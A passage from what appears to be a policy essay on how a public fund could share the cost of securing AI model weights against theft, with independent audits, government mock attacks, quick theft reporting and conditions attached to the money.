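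The company should keep paying a small part of the extra cost. The hypothetical developer gains $300 million a year from the extra protection, so it would agree to pay anything below that. If it paid 15 percent, or $225 million, and the public paid the other $1.275 billion, the developer would come out $75 million ahead. It would also have some reason to look for cheaper equipment, because it would keep 15 cents of every dollar it saved. In a real case, nobody would know the company's gain this precisely, and the company would have reason to understate it. A legal requirement would make the exact share less important, since the company could not refuse.

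### Checking the work and attaching conditions

A fund that pays for security has to check both the spending and the result. Mitch and colleagues found that companies in several industries often fell short when nobody independent checked them. The Department of Health and Human Services relied for years on health care providers' own assessments of how well they protected patient records, then audited a sample and found widespread failures. Outside checks can also fail. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious problems received certificates.

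The most convincing check on a developer would be a mock attack by government specialists using the methods on the list. Mock attacks on reactors have led owners to fix weaknesses that a review of paperwork would have missed. Accountants would also have to confirm that the company was still spending its own $1.0 billion before the fund paid for anything else. If the checks cost 1 percent as much as the extra protection, they would add $15 million a year, far less than the $600 million that an unconditional grant could waste.

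The checks also need a budget. The health department's staff of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. AI inspectors would oversee far fewer companies than health care investigators do, but they would need skills that AI companies pay very well for.

The conditions on the money should follow from its purpose. A developer that takes it could have to meet a deadline for fixing the weaknesses that testers find, and repay the money if it moves the protected weights to a less secure site. It could also have to report a suspected theft quickly. Nuclear plants notify the NRC of a security event within 15 minutes. A developer might need longer to confirm a theft, but it could send a first warning before finishing its investigation, so that other developers could check their networks for the same intruder.

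The government might also want conditions that have little to do with theft, such as a say in which customers the company serves or how the armed forces may use its models. Congress can decide those questions separately. If it put them in the security agreement, a developer that disagreed with the government about military work could lose its protection against spies, and the country would bear most of the loss.
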